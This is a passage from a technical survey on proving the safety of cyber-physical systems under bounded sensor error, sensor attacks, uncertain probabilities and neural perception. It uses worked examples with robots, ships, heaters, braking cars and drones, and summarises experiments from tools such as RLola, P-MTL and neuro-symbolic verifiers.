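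*Robust Runtime Monitoring with Slack Variables*, a short later paper by Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, uses a stricter standard. It calls a monitor robust to measurement noise if the monitor reports every true violation under any permitted sensor error. For an upper limit, this corresponds to p = 0. A monitor that raised an alarm at every step would also meet the definition, so the rate of false alarms has to be measured separately.

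### Keeping the memory bounded

Each reading adds a new slack variable, and a running total contains all of them, so after a million readings the equation for the robot's position would have a million error terms. A monitor that has to run indefinitely on a small computer cannot store them all.

The monitor can often replace several slack variables with one. If 5ε₁ + 5ε₂ appears in only one place, a single term 10ε′ covers exactly the same range, so the monitor can count the readings and store one coefficient. This also works with several output streams if every slack variable enters them in the same ratio. For example, if one stream adds twice every reading and another adds three times every reading, each random error enters them in the ratio 2:3, and one slack variable can replace them all.

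The 2024 paper identifies a class of specifications for which this merging is exact and the monitor needs only constant memory. In these specifications, each output may add fixed multiples of new readings to one earlier value of itself, and "if" conditions may choose between such formulas. The monitor keeps a separate counter for each case, such as each direction of the warehouse robot. The class excludes sequences like Fibonacci, in which each value depends on two earlier ones.

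When a robot can drive in any direction, an error in one move affects its x and y coordinates in a ratio that depends on the heading, so the ratio differs between moves in different directions. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) handles this general case by approximation. Together, the possible values of all streams form a zonotope, a symmetric shape such as a hexagon in two dimensions. When the number of slack variables exceeds a chosen limit, the monitor replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that needs fewer variables.

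The larger shape includes every possible state but also some impossible ones. If x = 10 + 2ε and y = 10 + 2ε, then x and y are equal, but after a crude merge that gives each its own slack variable, they appear to differ by up to 4. Because the new shape has the same centre, the effect on alarms depends predictably on p. When p is 0.5 or less, the approximation can add false alarms but cannot suppress an alarm that the exact calculation would raise. When p is 0.5 or more, it can only suppress alarms.

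### What the experiments measured

The 2024 experiment used randomly generated journeys of the warehouse robot. Interval arithmetic gave much wider position ranges than RLola because it could not cancel the offset when the robot reversed direction. RLola was the slowest of the three versions tested, but it processed 1,000 events in 3.5 milliseconds on a 2020 laptop.

Both ranges kept growing over time. After 100 moves, random errors of up to 1 unit each contribute 100 units of uncertainty, because they could all have the same sign. If the errors were independent and evenly spread over their range, their total would have a standard deviation of only about 6 units. A proved range can therefore be far wider than the total error a robot is likely to accumulate.

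For the robot that moves in any direction, Finkbeiner and colleagues compared six ways of simplifying the zonotope on ten journeys of 1,000 steps. The best had a false-positive rate of 2.5%, and the crudest, which encloses the zonotope in a box, had a rate of 6.6%. With a limit of 50 slack variables, the more accurate of the two methods they built into RLola stayed close to the exact range. All versions took less than 100 microseconds per event.

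Finkbeiner and colleagues also checked whether a real car journey, recorded as 5,500 events, qualified as a valid emissions test. They treated 1% to 20% of the events as uncertain, by 1% to 20%. RLola took 0.11 seconds on average, but both it and UnaaLola, an older tool that tracks errors less exactly, failed to confirm validity under the same noise settings. They suspect this is because of the "if" conditions in the specification. When noise makes a condition uncertain, the monitor must allow for both branches, which loses more precision than slack variables save. The journey was also close to breaking the test's rules even without the added uncertainty.

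These experiments support the claims about speed and width, but they don't show how well the error model fits a real sensor. The robots' errors came from the same model that the monitor uses, and the noise settings in the emissions study were added by hand. RLola requires every reading to arrive. The method in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring Under Uncertainties and Assumptions* also accepts missing inputs, and it lets the engineer declare assumptions that make the verdicts more precise.

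### One offset for the whole record

RLola grew out of the same group's earlier work on signal temporal logic. *A Truly Robust Signal Temporal Logic* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2022) starts from the set of all true histories that could have produced the recorded readings. The verdict is true if every such history satisfies the rule, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise.

Suppose an escort ship must always stay between 500 and 600 m from a tanker. Its sensor has the same error as before, a fixed offset of up to 40 m plus random noise of up to 10 m, and the log contains readings of 460 m and 640 m. Neither reading alone proves a violation, since the true distances could have been 510 m and 590 m. The STL margin of −40 m does not prove one either, because errors of up to 50 m could reverse its sign.

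Together, the two readings prove a violation. The first distance was legal only if the offset lowered the reading by at least 30 m, and the second only if the offset raised it by at least 30 m. Because a fixed offset cannot do both, the ship must have broken the rule at one or both moments, but the log is not enough to determine which.

Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that their method is exact, meaning that it returns "inconclusive" only when the readings do not determine the answer. This holds only for rules that compare weighted sums of signals at discrete moments. For other rules, the method can still give correct verdicts, but it may return "inconclusive" more often than necessary. With a linear model of the system's motion, the method can also draw conclusions about quantities that no sensor measured.

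A live RLola monitor discards old equations to save memory and checks each moment separately, so it would miss the escort ship's violation. *Precision in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2026) adds an offline check for complete recordings. A solver searches for a single true history that avoids every alarm condition at every step, and if none exists, the system must have broken a rule. An investigator could use this check after an incident, but it runs too late to prevent one. The extended RLola article, *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (2026), presents both the live and offline checks.

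### Controllers under sensor attack

Unlike a monitor's error, which produces a wrong verdict, a controller's error affects how the vehicle moves. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) measures how much safety a controller loses when an attacker shifts some of its sensor readings by up to a stated amount. The analysis does not model how the attacker does this, so it applies equally to a faulty sensor with the same maximum error.

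The models use separate variables for a physical quantity and its sensor reading. In one example, a cooling system checks the temperature at least once a minute and switches on above 100 degrees. The temperature rises by 1 degree a minute with the cooling off and falls by half a degree a minute with it on. It starts at 100 degrees and must not exceed 105. With a correct sensor, it never exceeds 101. If an attacker can lower the reading by 2 degrees, the cooling may stay off until the true temperature passes 102, and the peak is 103.

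Forward safety is the shortest distance between the states the system can reach and the unsafe states. Here the attack reduces it from 4 degrees to 2. Forward robustness is the forward safety under attack divided by the forward safety without the attack, which is 0.5 in this case. A value of 1 means that the attack does not reduce forward safety.

Backward safety is the shortest distance between the permitted starting states and the starting states that could lead to an accident. Backward robustness is again this distance under attack divided by the distance without an attack.

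Xiang and colleagues' example of a self-braking car helps show that the two can differ. The car travels at 100 km/h and needs to start braking at least 40 m from an obstacle. It normally starts at 60 m, but an attacker can make the obstacle seem 10 m farther away, so braking starts at 50 m. If the car needs all 40 m to stop, it stops 10 m from the obstacle instead of 20 m, and its forward robustness is 0.5.

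Suppose the specification also requires that obstacles first appear at least 100 m ahead. With or without the attack, a start is dangerous only if the obstacle appears less than 40 m away, because the car brakes immediately if it appears at 40 to 50 m. Backward safety therefore remains 60 m, and backward robustness is 1. But if the attacker could shift the reading by 25 m, the car would not brake until the obstacle was 35 m away and would hit it even from a permitted start.

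Xiang and colleagues apply their definitions to two larger case studies, an autonomous vehicle that must avoid a collision and a water tank. It is hard to calculate every state these systems can reach, so they prove a limit on how far the attacked system can deviate from the original. The loss of safety cannot exceed that limit. For the braking car, the limit is 10 m, which guarantees a gap of at least 10 m without a separate safety analysis of the attacked car.

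These ratios, like the relative loss of a detector's score, do not show the absolute values, so designers also need the margins themselves. The margins combine all the variables of a state into one distance and depend on the choice of units, as combined STL margins do.

### Rewriting the controller's rules

If a controller is unsafe under sensor error, its designers can change what it is allowed to do. Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021) automate this step in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*. Their software takes a specification written for perfect sensors, adds a stated sensor error, and looks for a version that is safe despite that error.

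Their example is a pool heater that must keep the water between 30 and 40 °C. Under the original rules, the controller heats the water if it is below 30 °C, cools it if above 40 °C, and otherwise may make any change that stays within the range. These rules fail if the sensor can be off by up to 3 °C. If the water is at 32 °C but the sensor shows 29 °C, the controller may heat it by 11 °C, to 43 °C.

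The first rewriting method keeps only actions that the original rules allow at every temperature consistent with the reading. A reading of 29 °C means a true temperature between 26 and 32 °C. If the water is below 30 °C, the heater must bring it to between 30 and 40 °C, and only an increase of 4 to 10 °C guarantees this. If the water is between 30 and 32 °C, any increase up to 8 °C is acceptable. An increase of 4 to 8 °C satisfies both rules.

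In a second version of the heater, an "ecological" rule limits changes to 4 °C when the water is already in the safe range. The first method then works only for sensor errors of up to 2 °C. With an error of 3 °C, for example, a reading of 27 °C could mean that the water is at 24 °C, which requires an increase of at least 6 °C, or at 30 °C, where the rule forbids an increase of more than 4 °C.

The second method drops the requirement to satisfy every original rule and looks for any available action that keeps the water safe. At a reading of 27 °C, it can heat the water by 6 to 10 °C. The method tolerates sensor errors of up to 5 °C, but the controller may break the ecological limit when the water is already warm enough. No method can guarantee safety with larger errors, because the possible temperatures then span more than the 10 °C width of the safe range. The designers then have to buy a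 better sensor or relax the safety rule.

The proof assumes that the heater changes the temperature by exactly the commanded amount. The rewritten specification can also become large, because n original actions give up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that the controller might have to consider. The software removes combinations that cannot occur. In the heater example with a 3 °C error, for instance, no sensor reading leaves heating, cooling and doing neither all possible.

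### When the error bound is wrong

The main objection to all these proofs is that engineers often guess the error bounds, and real sensors sometimes exceed them. The 2022 STL paper treats the bounds on a sensor's data sheet as a contract between its manufacturer and its user, and every conclusion depends on the sensor staying within those bounds. A single reading can fall far outside them. Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues, in *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an artificial pancreas that receives a glucose reading of 200 between readings of 70 to 80.

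Filtering out such readings creates another threshold. Their example replaces any reading of 300 or more with the last accepted value. If that value was 90, a reading of 299 passes through and a reading of 301 becomes 90, so a change of 2 in the input changes the output by 209. This contradicts their argument that, with the filter, a change in the input either passes through unchanged or has no effect.

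The assumed form of the error can also be wrong. According to the 2022 paper, relative errors may suit sensors with automatically adjusted amplification better than fixed errors do. A shared error of 5% would be 27 m at 540 m and 30 m at 600 m, so it would not cancel completely.

Engineers can measure the bounds, but a sensor's later errors can exceed the largest error found during calibration. If a new reading is taken under the same conditions as 1,000 calibration readings, it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of having the largest error. At ten readings a second, the error would exceed the measured bound about once every 100 seconds on average. The calibration may not apply at all in fog or after the sensor is damaged.

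It is often more useful to calculate the largest error that the proof can tolerate. In the shared-offset example, the proof of growth holds as long as the random error of each reading is below 30 m, three times the assumed 10 m. Kobayashi and colleagues likewise derive limits of 2 °C and 5 °C. An engineer then only has to show that the sensor's error is below the limit, and a wide margin allows for a poor estimate of that error.

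Checks during operation can detect some violations of the assumed error bounds. If the distance between two vessels can change by at most 5 m/s and each reading has up to 10 m of random error, readings taken one second apart should differ by no more than 25 m. A jump of 60 m means that some assumption is false, and the system can switch to a fallback. But this check cannot detect a constant offset of 80 m where the proof allowed 40 m, because the offset cancels in the difference. Detecting it requires a second sensor or a known reference distance.

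If a bound on sensor error holds only with some probability, a proof that relies on it becomes less certain with each reading it uses. When each reading stays within its bound 99.9% of the time, the conclusion of a proof that uses two readings holds at least 99.8% of the time. If a robot calculates its position by adding up 1,000 independent readings, the chance that all of them stay within their bounds is only 37%. The calculated position may still be right in the other cases, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

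## Proofs for neural perception and uncertain probabilities

The proofs for bounded sensor error treat the rest of the system as exactly known, but many reasoning systems also depend on estimated probabilities and neural networks. An analyst can prove a limit on how much an uncertain probability can change the system's conclusion. To prove limits for a system that uses a neural network, the analyst traces a whole range of images through the network's layers and then through the rules that use its output.

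### Ranges of probabilities

The radar in the earlier example misses an estimated 2% of small boats, but the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 5%. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a boat lies ahead, the radar shows no echo, and it never shows an echo where there is nothing. If m is the miss rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(boat | no echo) = 0.2m / (0.2m + 0.8).

This probability is 0.5% at the estimated miss rate, but it ranges from 0.25% to 1.2% as m goes from 1% to 5%. If the ship must slow down whenever the probability exceeds 1%, it need not do so based on the single estimate, but the range extends above the threshold, so the decision remains open.

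The lowest and highest answers occur at the two ends of m's range. This holds when any single probability varies in a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that directly influence it. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) gives the general form of the answer as (am + b)/(cm + d), where a, b, c and d depend on the network. As m increases, this function only rises or only falls, so two calculations are enough to find the range.

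If n numbers are uncertain, the extremes still lie at combinations of endpoints, but there are 2ⁿ combinations. A network whose tables contain ranges or sets of probabilities is a credal network. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) gives a small example with 4¹⁸ combinations, about 69 billion. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) proves that the problem of finding the extremes is NP-complete even for polytrees, networks with at most one path between any two variables, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) points out that polytrees with only yes/no variables are an exception.

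Approximate methods are faster, but only outer approximations support a proof, because the range they give encloses the correct one. An inner approximation, such as the range found by trying random combinations, can miss the worst case.

### The Chan–Darwiche bound

Chan and Darwiche found a limit that requires no calculation on the network. Write O(p) = p/(1 − p) for the odds of a probability p. If one table entry of a yes/no variable changes from p to p′, and the answer to some query changes from q to q′ as a result, then

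|ln O(q′) − ln O(q)| ≤ |ln O(p′) − ln O(p)|.

The odds of the answer change by at most the same factor as the odds of the table entry. If an engineer lowers an entry from 0.8 to 0.7, its odds fall from 4 to 7/3, a factor of 12/7. An answer of 0.90 has odds of 9, so the new odds lie between 5.25 and about 15.4, and the new answer lies between about 0.84 and 0.94. The bound extends in both directions because lowering an entry can raise some answers and lower others.

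The proof begins with very small changes, for which Chan and Darwiche show that

|dq/dp| ≤ q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)).

Dividing both sides by q(1 − q) separates the two probabilities, and integrating 1/(q(1 − q)) gives ln O(q). The result holds for a network of any shape.

Small probabilities need the most care. When the radar's miss rate rises from 2% to 5%, its odds grow by a factor of 2.58, so an answer of 0.90 could move to between 0.78 and 0.96. This change of three percentage points can shift the answer more than the earlier change of ten. In the boat example, the odds of a boat grow by a factor of 2.5, close to the limit of 2.58.

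Chan and Darwiche found the same effect in a fire alarm network. People were leaving a building but there was no smoke, and the network gave a 50% probability that someone had tampered with the alarm. Raising the prior probability of tampering from 2% to 3.6% was enough to increase this to 65%. The bound also showed that this change would keep the probability of fire, previously 2.9%, between 1.6% and 5.3%. A full calculation gave 2.1%.

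A designer can work backward from the bound to decide which entries to measure carefully. To keep an answer of 0.90 between 0.85 and 0.95, the odds of an entry can change by a factor of at most 1.59. This allows an entry of 0.8 to lie between 0.72 and 0.86, but an entry of 0.02 only between about 0.013 and 0.031.

The bound gives no guarantee when an entry changes to or from exactly 0, because the change in log-odds is then infinite. If a designer assumes that the radar never misses a boat, the system will rule out a boat after one empty sweep, whatever the other evidence. For a variable with more than two values, such as "buoy, boat or tanker", the factor in the bound is the largest ratio of new to old probability divided by the smallest. A change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a factor of 3.

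When several entries change, their factors multiply. If the ship uses one wrong miss rate for two sweeps, the odds of a boat in the example change by a factor of 6.25. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012), Chan and Darwiche look for the combination of changes that produces a required answer while changing the model least.

### From an image to a probability

In a neuro-symbolic system, the uncertain probabilities come from a neural network and change with the image. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) calculates how much the final probability can change when every pixel may change slightly.

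The main example is a car with two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One network detects red lights and cars ahead, and the other chooses whether to accelerate or brake. The car must brake if there is a red light or a car ahead, and it must take exactly one of the two actions. The system outputs the probability that its perceptions and its action together obey these rules. An image counts as robust if this probability stays above 0.5 under every permitted change of the pixels.

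Weighted model counting computes the probability. It takes every combination of true and false facts that obeys the rules, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds up the products:

WMC(φ) = Σ over combinations that satisfy φ of ∏ (probability of each fact as it stands in the combination).

Suppose the networks output 0.8 for "car ahead", 0.6 for "red light", 0.7 for "brake" and 0.3 for "accelerate". Braking obeys the rules whatever is ahead, so it contributes 0.7. Accelerating obeys them only if there is neither a car nor a red light, which contributes 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.024. The total is 0.724, and the general formula is

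p = (1 − car)(1 − red)(1 − brake) + brake.

The formula depends on how the action network produces its output. Both actions share one softmax, a function that turns a network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so "accelerate" always equals 1 − brake. If the two had independent weights, some of the probability would go to cases in which the car does both or neither. The formula would then be

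p = brake(1 − accelerate) + (1 − car)(1 − red) · accelerate · (1 − brake),

and the same four numbers would give 0.497 instead of 0.724.

With 30 facts there are more than a billion combinations, too many to list for every image. Software therefore compiles the rules once into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes, arranged so that no two alternatives under an "or" can be true together. Replacing "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition and "not x" with 1 − x turns it into an arithmetic circuit. Because the alternatives exclude each other, the additions don't count any combination twice. Compilation can take very long, but each new image then needs only one pass through the circuit.

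### Bounding the networks and the circuit

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for every pixel and uses interval arithmetic to calculate a range for each later value in the network. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The next layer takes these output ranges as its input. If the final score for "brake" lies between 1.0 and 1.6 and the score for "accelerate" between 0.2 and 0.8, the softmax gives "brake" a probability between about 0.55 and 0.80.

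Let the ranges for the other network be 0.6 to 0.9 for "car" and 0.4 to 0.7 for "red". The probability of obeying the rules rises with "brake" and falls with "car" and "red", so its extremes are

lowest: 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.55 ≈ 0.564

highest: 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 0.848.

An ordinary interval calculation has the aliasing problem again if it treats "accelerate" as a separate input between 0.2 and 0.45. To get the lowest value, it combines "brake" at 0.55 with "accelerate" at 0.2, although the two must add up to 1. Treating them as independent widens the result to between 0.556 and 0.908.

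In this example both calculations prove that the image is robust, but the exact calculation can succeed where the interval calculation fails. If "brake" could fall to 0.49, the exact minimum would be 0.505, which is still high enough. The interval calculation would give 0.496, which is too low to prove robustness.

### Why the exact range is hard to compute

No variable in the arithmetic circuit's formula has a power higher than one. If all variables but one are fixed, the result is linear in the remaining variable, so its extremes lie at the ends of that variable's range. An exact method can therefore check every combination of endpoints, of which there are 8 for the braking rule and 2ⁿ for n facts. Without a compiled circuit, each combination requires a new weighted model count.

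Manginas and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP^#P-hard. NP covers search problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and #P covers problems of counting solutions. An NP^#P-hard problem is at least as hard as any search in which checking a candidate may require such a count. The two steps above are not enough to prove this, since a cleverer method might avoid checking all the combinations.

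A special case shows why such a method is unlikely. Suppose a formula has two groups of facts, where each fact in the first group can have any probability from 0 to 1 and each fact in the second has probability 0.5. The formula's highest possible probability then exceeds 0.5 exactly when some setting of the first group satisfies the formula for more than half of the settings of the second. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard hard problem called E-MAJSAT. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) uses nearly the same construction to prove that inference in credal networks is hard.

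The published version of the driving paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), states more precisely that a yes/no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete. PP problems ask whether a majority of cases satisfy a formula. Deciding this and counting the satisfying cases are equally hard, because the count can be found by answering several majority questions.

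Compiling the rules in advance avoids repeated counting but still requires a search through endpoints. Manginas and colleagues also avoid the search by joining the networks and the circuit into a single computation and passing intervals through it. The resulting range always contains the exact range, so a minimum above 0.5 is a valid proof.

### Adding handwritten digits

Manginas and colleagues tested how the method scales using MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each case contains two to six images, and the system must output the sum of the digits. A network with two convolutional and two linear layers reads single digits with 98% accuracy. For each possible sum, the circuit adds up the probabilities of all the digit combinations that produce it, so the circuit grows with the number of digits while the network stays the same.

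They compared a method that uses intervals throughout with a hybrid that uses intervals for the network and an exact solver for the circuit. Each setting had a limit of 72 hours. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, the hybrid verified nothing within the limit for five or six digits. With changes of up to 0.001, it finished fewer than 5% of the six-digit cases. The interval method finished every setting on a single processor thread, while the solver could use up to 1,024 threads.

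The table shows the share of cases that each method verified for changes of up to 0.001.

| Digits per sum | Hybrid method | Intervals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The faster method lost at most 1.64 percentage points. But both methods use intervals in the network, so the comparison measures only the imprecision that the circuit adds. More sums may be robust than either method could verify. Misread digits also explain part of the decline. If errors are independent, a network with 98% accuracy reads all five digits correctly only about 90% of the time.

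Exact verification of the network would remove the remaining imprecision, but it is slow. Marabou, a widely used exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

### The driving experiment

For the braking rules, Manginas and colleagues used ROAD-R, a dataset of 22 labelled dashcam videos. They took a frame every two seconds and kept the 3,143 in which the car obeyed the rules. Each frame has 240 × 320 pixels with three colour channels, or 230,400 values. The two networks, an object detector and an action selector, each have four convolutional layers and two linear layers. Both were trained on 80% of the frames and tested on the rest, about 630 frames, where the object detector was right 97.2% of the time and the action selector 96.3%.

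| Largest change per pixel value | Verified share of test frames |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

Each frame took about 0.09 seconds. The hybrid method gave nearly identical results because the circuit for these rules is tiny and most of the imprecision comes from the networks. This imprecision also explains the 0% in the last row. The calculated ranges had become too wide to prove anything, which does not mean that such changes make the car break the rules.

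The permitted changes are extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the 256 brightness levels of an 8-bit image are about 0.0039 apart. The largest change in the table is about a quarter of that gap, so no other 8-bit image lies within the range. The experiment shows that the calculation is fast enough for realistic images, but the verified changes are smaller than most real disturbances. Manginas and colleagues expect that certified training, which trains a network to be easy to verify, would allow their method to handle substantially larger changes.

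### What a verified image leaves open

A haze that adds 10% white to every pixel raises a dark value of 0.20 to 0.28, a change 80 times as large as the largest in the experiment. Allowing every pixel to change independently by 0.08 would model fog poorly, because it would include countless images that no weather could produce. An analyst could instead describe fog by its density and verify a range of densities, but the proof would apply to real fog only to the extent that the description matches it. Tests with fog and noise measure how these disturbances affect driving models in practice, but they do not cover every case.

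The probability also depends on the networks' estimates. Suppose the light is red, but the networks give "red" and "car" probabilities of 0.02 each and "accelerate" a probability of 0.97. The formula then gives a 96% probability that the car is obeying the rules, even though it is driving through a red light. A car that always brakes gets a perfect score, like the computer that always outputs "hold course", because p = 1 whenever "brake" has probability 1.

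The rules themselves may be incomplete or wrong. The braking rules do not mention pedestrians, and taken literally they require the car to brake for any car ahead, even one moving at the same speed. The experiment avoided this second problem by counting only stopped cars.

Multiplying (1 − car) by (1 − red) also assumes that cars and red lights occur independently. If "car" and "red" each have probability 0.5 and "brake" has probability 0.4, the formula gives 0.55. But if exactly one of the two is always present, the true probability is 0.40, which is below the limit for a robust image. If they always appear together, it is 0.70. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) connects this assumption with reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies the rules with the wrong concepts. The braking formula allows such a shortcut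 because swapping "car" and "red" does not change its value, so training on the formula alone could not teach a network which is which. Manginas and colleagues avoided this problem by training on labels for each fact.

### Newer methods

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 address parts of these problems. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, 2025) narrows the ranges inside a network by running sampled inputs through it. The method can certify input changes up to 3.31 times as large as related work can, but with a confidence of at least 99% instead of certainty. For the driving networks, even a threefold increase would leave the certified changes below one brightness step.

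With large rule sets, counting the combinations is hard even for a single fixed image. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) notes that even approximating the count with guarantees is NP-hard. *DPNL* (2026) offers a method that can stop early and still return certified bounds. For example, if it has examined combinations with a total probability of 0.9, and those that obey the rules add up to 0.7, the answer must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. These bounds account for the unfinished calculation but not for changes to the image, so a robustness proof would have to account for both.

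An error in the compiler could also invalidate a proof. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026) rules out such errors in its own compiler with a proof in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof shows that the circuit computes the intended probability, but not that the engineer wrote the right rules.

Other methods use a probability distribution over inputs instead of considering every image within a range. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability of an output and refine them step by step. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the inputs into regions and looks for those that are entirely safe or entirely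 unsafe. Both methods prove bounds on the probability that a network meets a specification. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, check robustness around a sample of inputs and derive a probabilistic guarantee for the whole classifier. The sample size does not depend on the number of input values, which helps with images.

*NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) combines a language model with exhaustive checking to address errors in the model of the environment. The language model reads a description of the system and lists the physically possible ways the environment could deviate from its model. A symbolic algorithm then checks the controller against these deviations. If the language model wrongly classifies a deviation as impossible, the check does not cover it.

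## Experiments on logical reasoning over noisy data streams

Stream reasoning means updating logical conclusions as each new reading arrives. A drone must check whether it is breaking a rule while it is still flying, but its computer does not have the memory to store every reading or the time to recheck the whole flight ten times a second. RLola solves this problem for errors with a known bound. The systems in this section instead attach probabilities to uncertain data, and researchers have tested several by adding noise to simulated or recorded streams.

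A technique called progression limits the memory and computation needed to check a rule. Suppose a drone that sinks below 10 m must be above 10 m again within 5 seconds. When a reading of 9 m arrives, the program rewrites the rule as "rise above 10 m within the next 5 seconds". If the reading one second later is 9.5 m, the rule becomes "rise above 10 m within the next 4 seconds". The program can then delete both readings, because the rewritten rule contains everything it still needs. Each step takes time proportional to the length of the current rule. Some rules grow exponentially as the program rewrites them, but time limits such as the 5 seconds here restrict the growth.

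### From a reading to a verdict

In 2016, Tiger and Heintz, in *Stream Reasoning using Temporal Logic and Predictive Probabilistic State Models*, combined progression with probabilities. Their language, P-MTL, extends metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. It connects a sensor to a verdict in six steps, which they illustrate with a robot that plays football:

1. A camera measures the position of the ball.
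2. The program uses the measurement to update a model of the ball's motion.
3. The model gives an estimate of the current position, in the form of a probability distribution.
4. If the rule concerns another time, the model predicts the distribution for that time.
5. The program calculates the probability of a statement, such as "the ball is inside the field".
6. It compares this probability with a threshold, and the result is true or false.

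A drone that must stay above 3 m shows the arithmetic. Before a new reading, its model estimates an altitude of 3.3 m with a standard deviation s of 0.3 m. The sensor then reads 3.6 m with a standard deviation r of 0.4 m. A Kalman filter, the standard method for this step, gives the reading the weight

K = s² / (s² + r²) = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

The new estimate is 3.3 + 0.36 × 0.3 ≈ 3.41 m, and its standard deviation is s√(1 − K) = 0.24 m. The 3 m limit is 1.7 standard deviations below the estimate, so the drone is above the limit with a probability of 95.5%. This satisfies a rule that requires 95% but not one that requires 99%. If the model predicts the same altitude for one second later, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the probability drops to 79% and the drone satisfies neither rule.

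Tiger and Heintz (2020), in *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, gave part of P-MTL a firmer mathematical basis by extending STL. Their example is a drone whose estimated position lies just outside a no-fly zone. A program that looks only at this position concludes the drone is outside. The probability that it is inside is 10% with some uncertainty about the position and 40% with more. If the edge of the zone is straight and the errors follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about five times as large in the 40% case as in the 10% case, or about 20 m compared with 4 m if the estimated position is 5 m from the edge.

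The 2016 paper works through examples without measuring performance. The 2020 paper contains two experiments with simulated drones.

### Four altitude monitors

In the first experiment, a drone repeatedly rose and sank while four monitors checked whether it was above 3 m. The sensor took ten readings a second for 300 seconds. The standard deviation of the sensor noise varied between 0.01 m and 0.4 m, and the monitors that used a filter received its current value.

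| Condition for "high enough" | Violations missed | False alarms while high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading above 3 m | 31.7% | 7.4% |
| Filtered estimate above 3 m | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Filtered estimate above 3.784 m | 0% | 65.6% |
| Probability of being above 3 m greater than 95% | 0.15% | 18.7% |

Filtering alone more than halved the missed violations. The probability rule missed almost none, and it raised far fewer false alarms than the fixed safety margin because its margin shrinks when the sensor is accurate. At a standard deviation of 0.01 m, it requires less than 2 cm of extra height.

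The comparison put the fixed margin at a disadvantage, however. Tiger and Heintz set it at 1.96 times the largest sensor error, whereas a 95% probability of being above a limit requires only 1.64 times the error, or 0.66 m. The filter also reduces the error below that of the raw sensor, so a smaller margin still might have been enough. And if the drone followed the published formula for its flight, it never rose above 3.7 m, so even a monitor with perfect information would have raised the alarm the whole time with a limit of 3.784 m. The experiment supports a margin that varies with the uncertainty, but a better chosen fixed margin would probably have reduced the difference in performance.

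A 95% threshold also applies to each moment separately, so a rule that the drone must be "always above 3 m with 95% probability" permits a risk much larger than 5% over a whole flight. Tiger and Heintz calculate that if an altitude has an independent 95% chance of lying within its stated range at each of 25 moments, it has a 72% chance of leaving the range at least once.

The paper gives bounds on how quickly the monitor responds, but no running times. If the readings are exact and at most Δ seconds apart, the monitor always detects any violation that lasts at least Δ seconds, and it warns within Δ seconds plus the computing time. At ten readings a second, Δ is 0.1 seconds. To catch shorter violations, the monitor can also check estimated altitudes between readings. Checking K points instead of one takes K times as much computation to evaluate the probabilities, and it works only if the model's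 probability that the drone is high enough is never too high. The estimates between readings are less certain, so they cause more false alarms.

### When the predictions are wrong

The second experiment used a detailed simulator of a commercial drone near a no-fly zone. One monitor raised an alarm unless the drone had a probability above 95% of still being in the permitted area one second later. In one test, the drone flew quickly towards the zone and stopped 1.5 m short of it. The monitor still raised an alarm, because its filter assumed a constant speed and did not account for the braking. The drone's actual position was far outside the filter's 95% probability range.

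Another monitor can detect this kind of error by comparing the current position with the prediction made one second earlier. It raises an alarm if the two are inconsistent. In the simulation, it raised an alarm in two of five flights, both with fast manoeuvres. The alarm does not identify the cause, which could be a poor motion model, an overly aggressive controller or an outside force such as wind. It also comes after the prediction has failed, which is too late to help with the first error.

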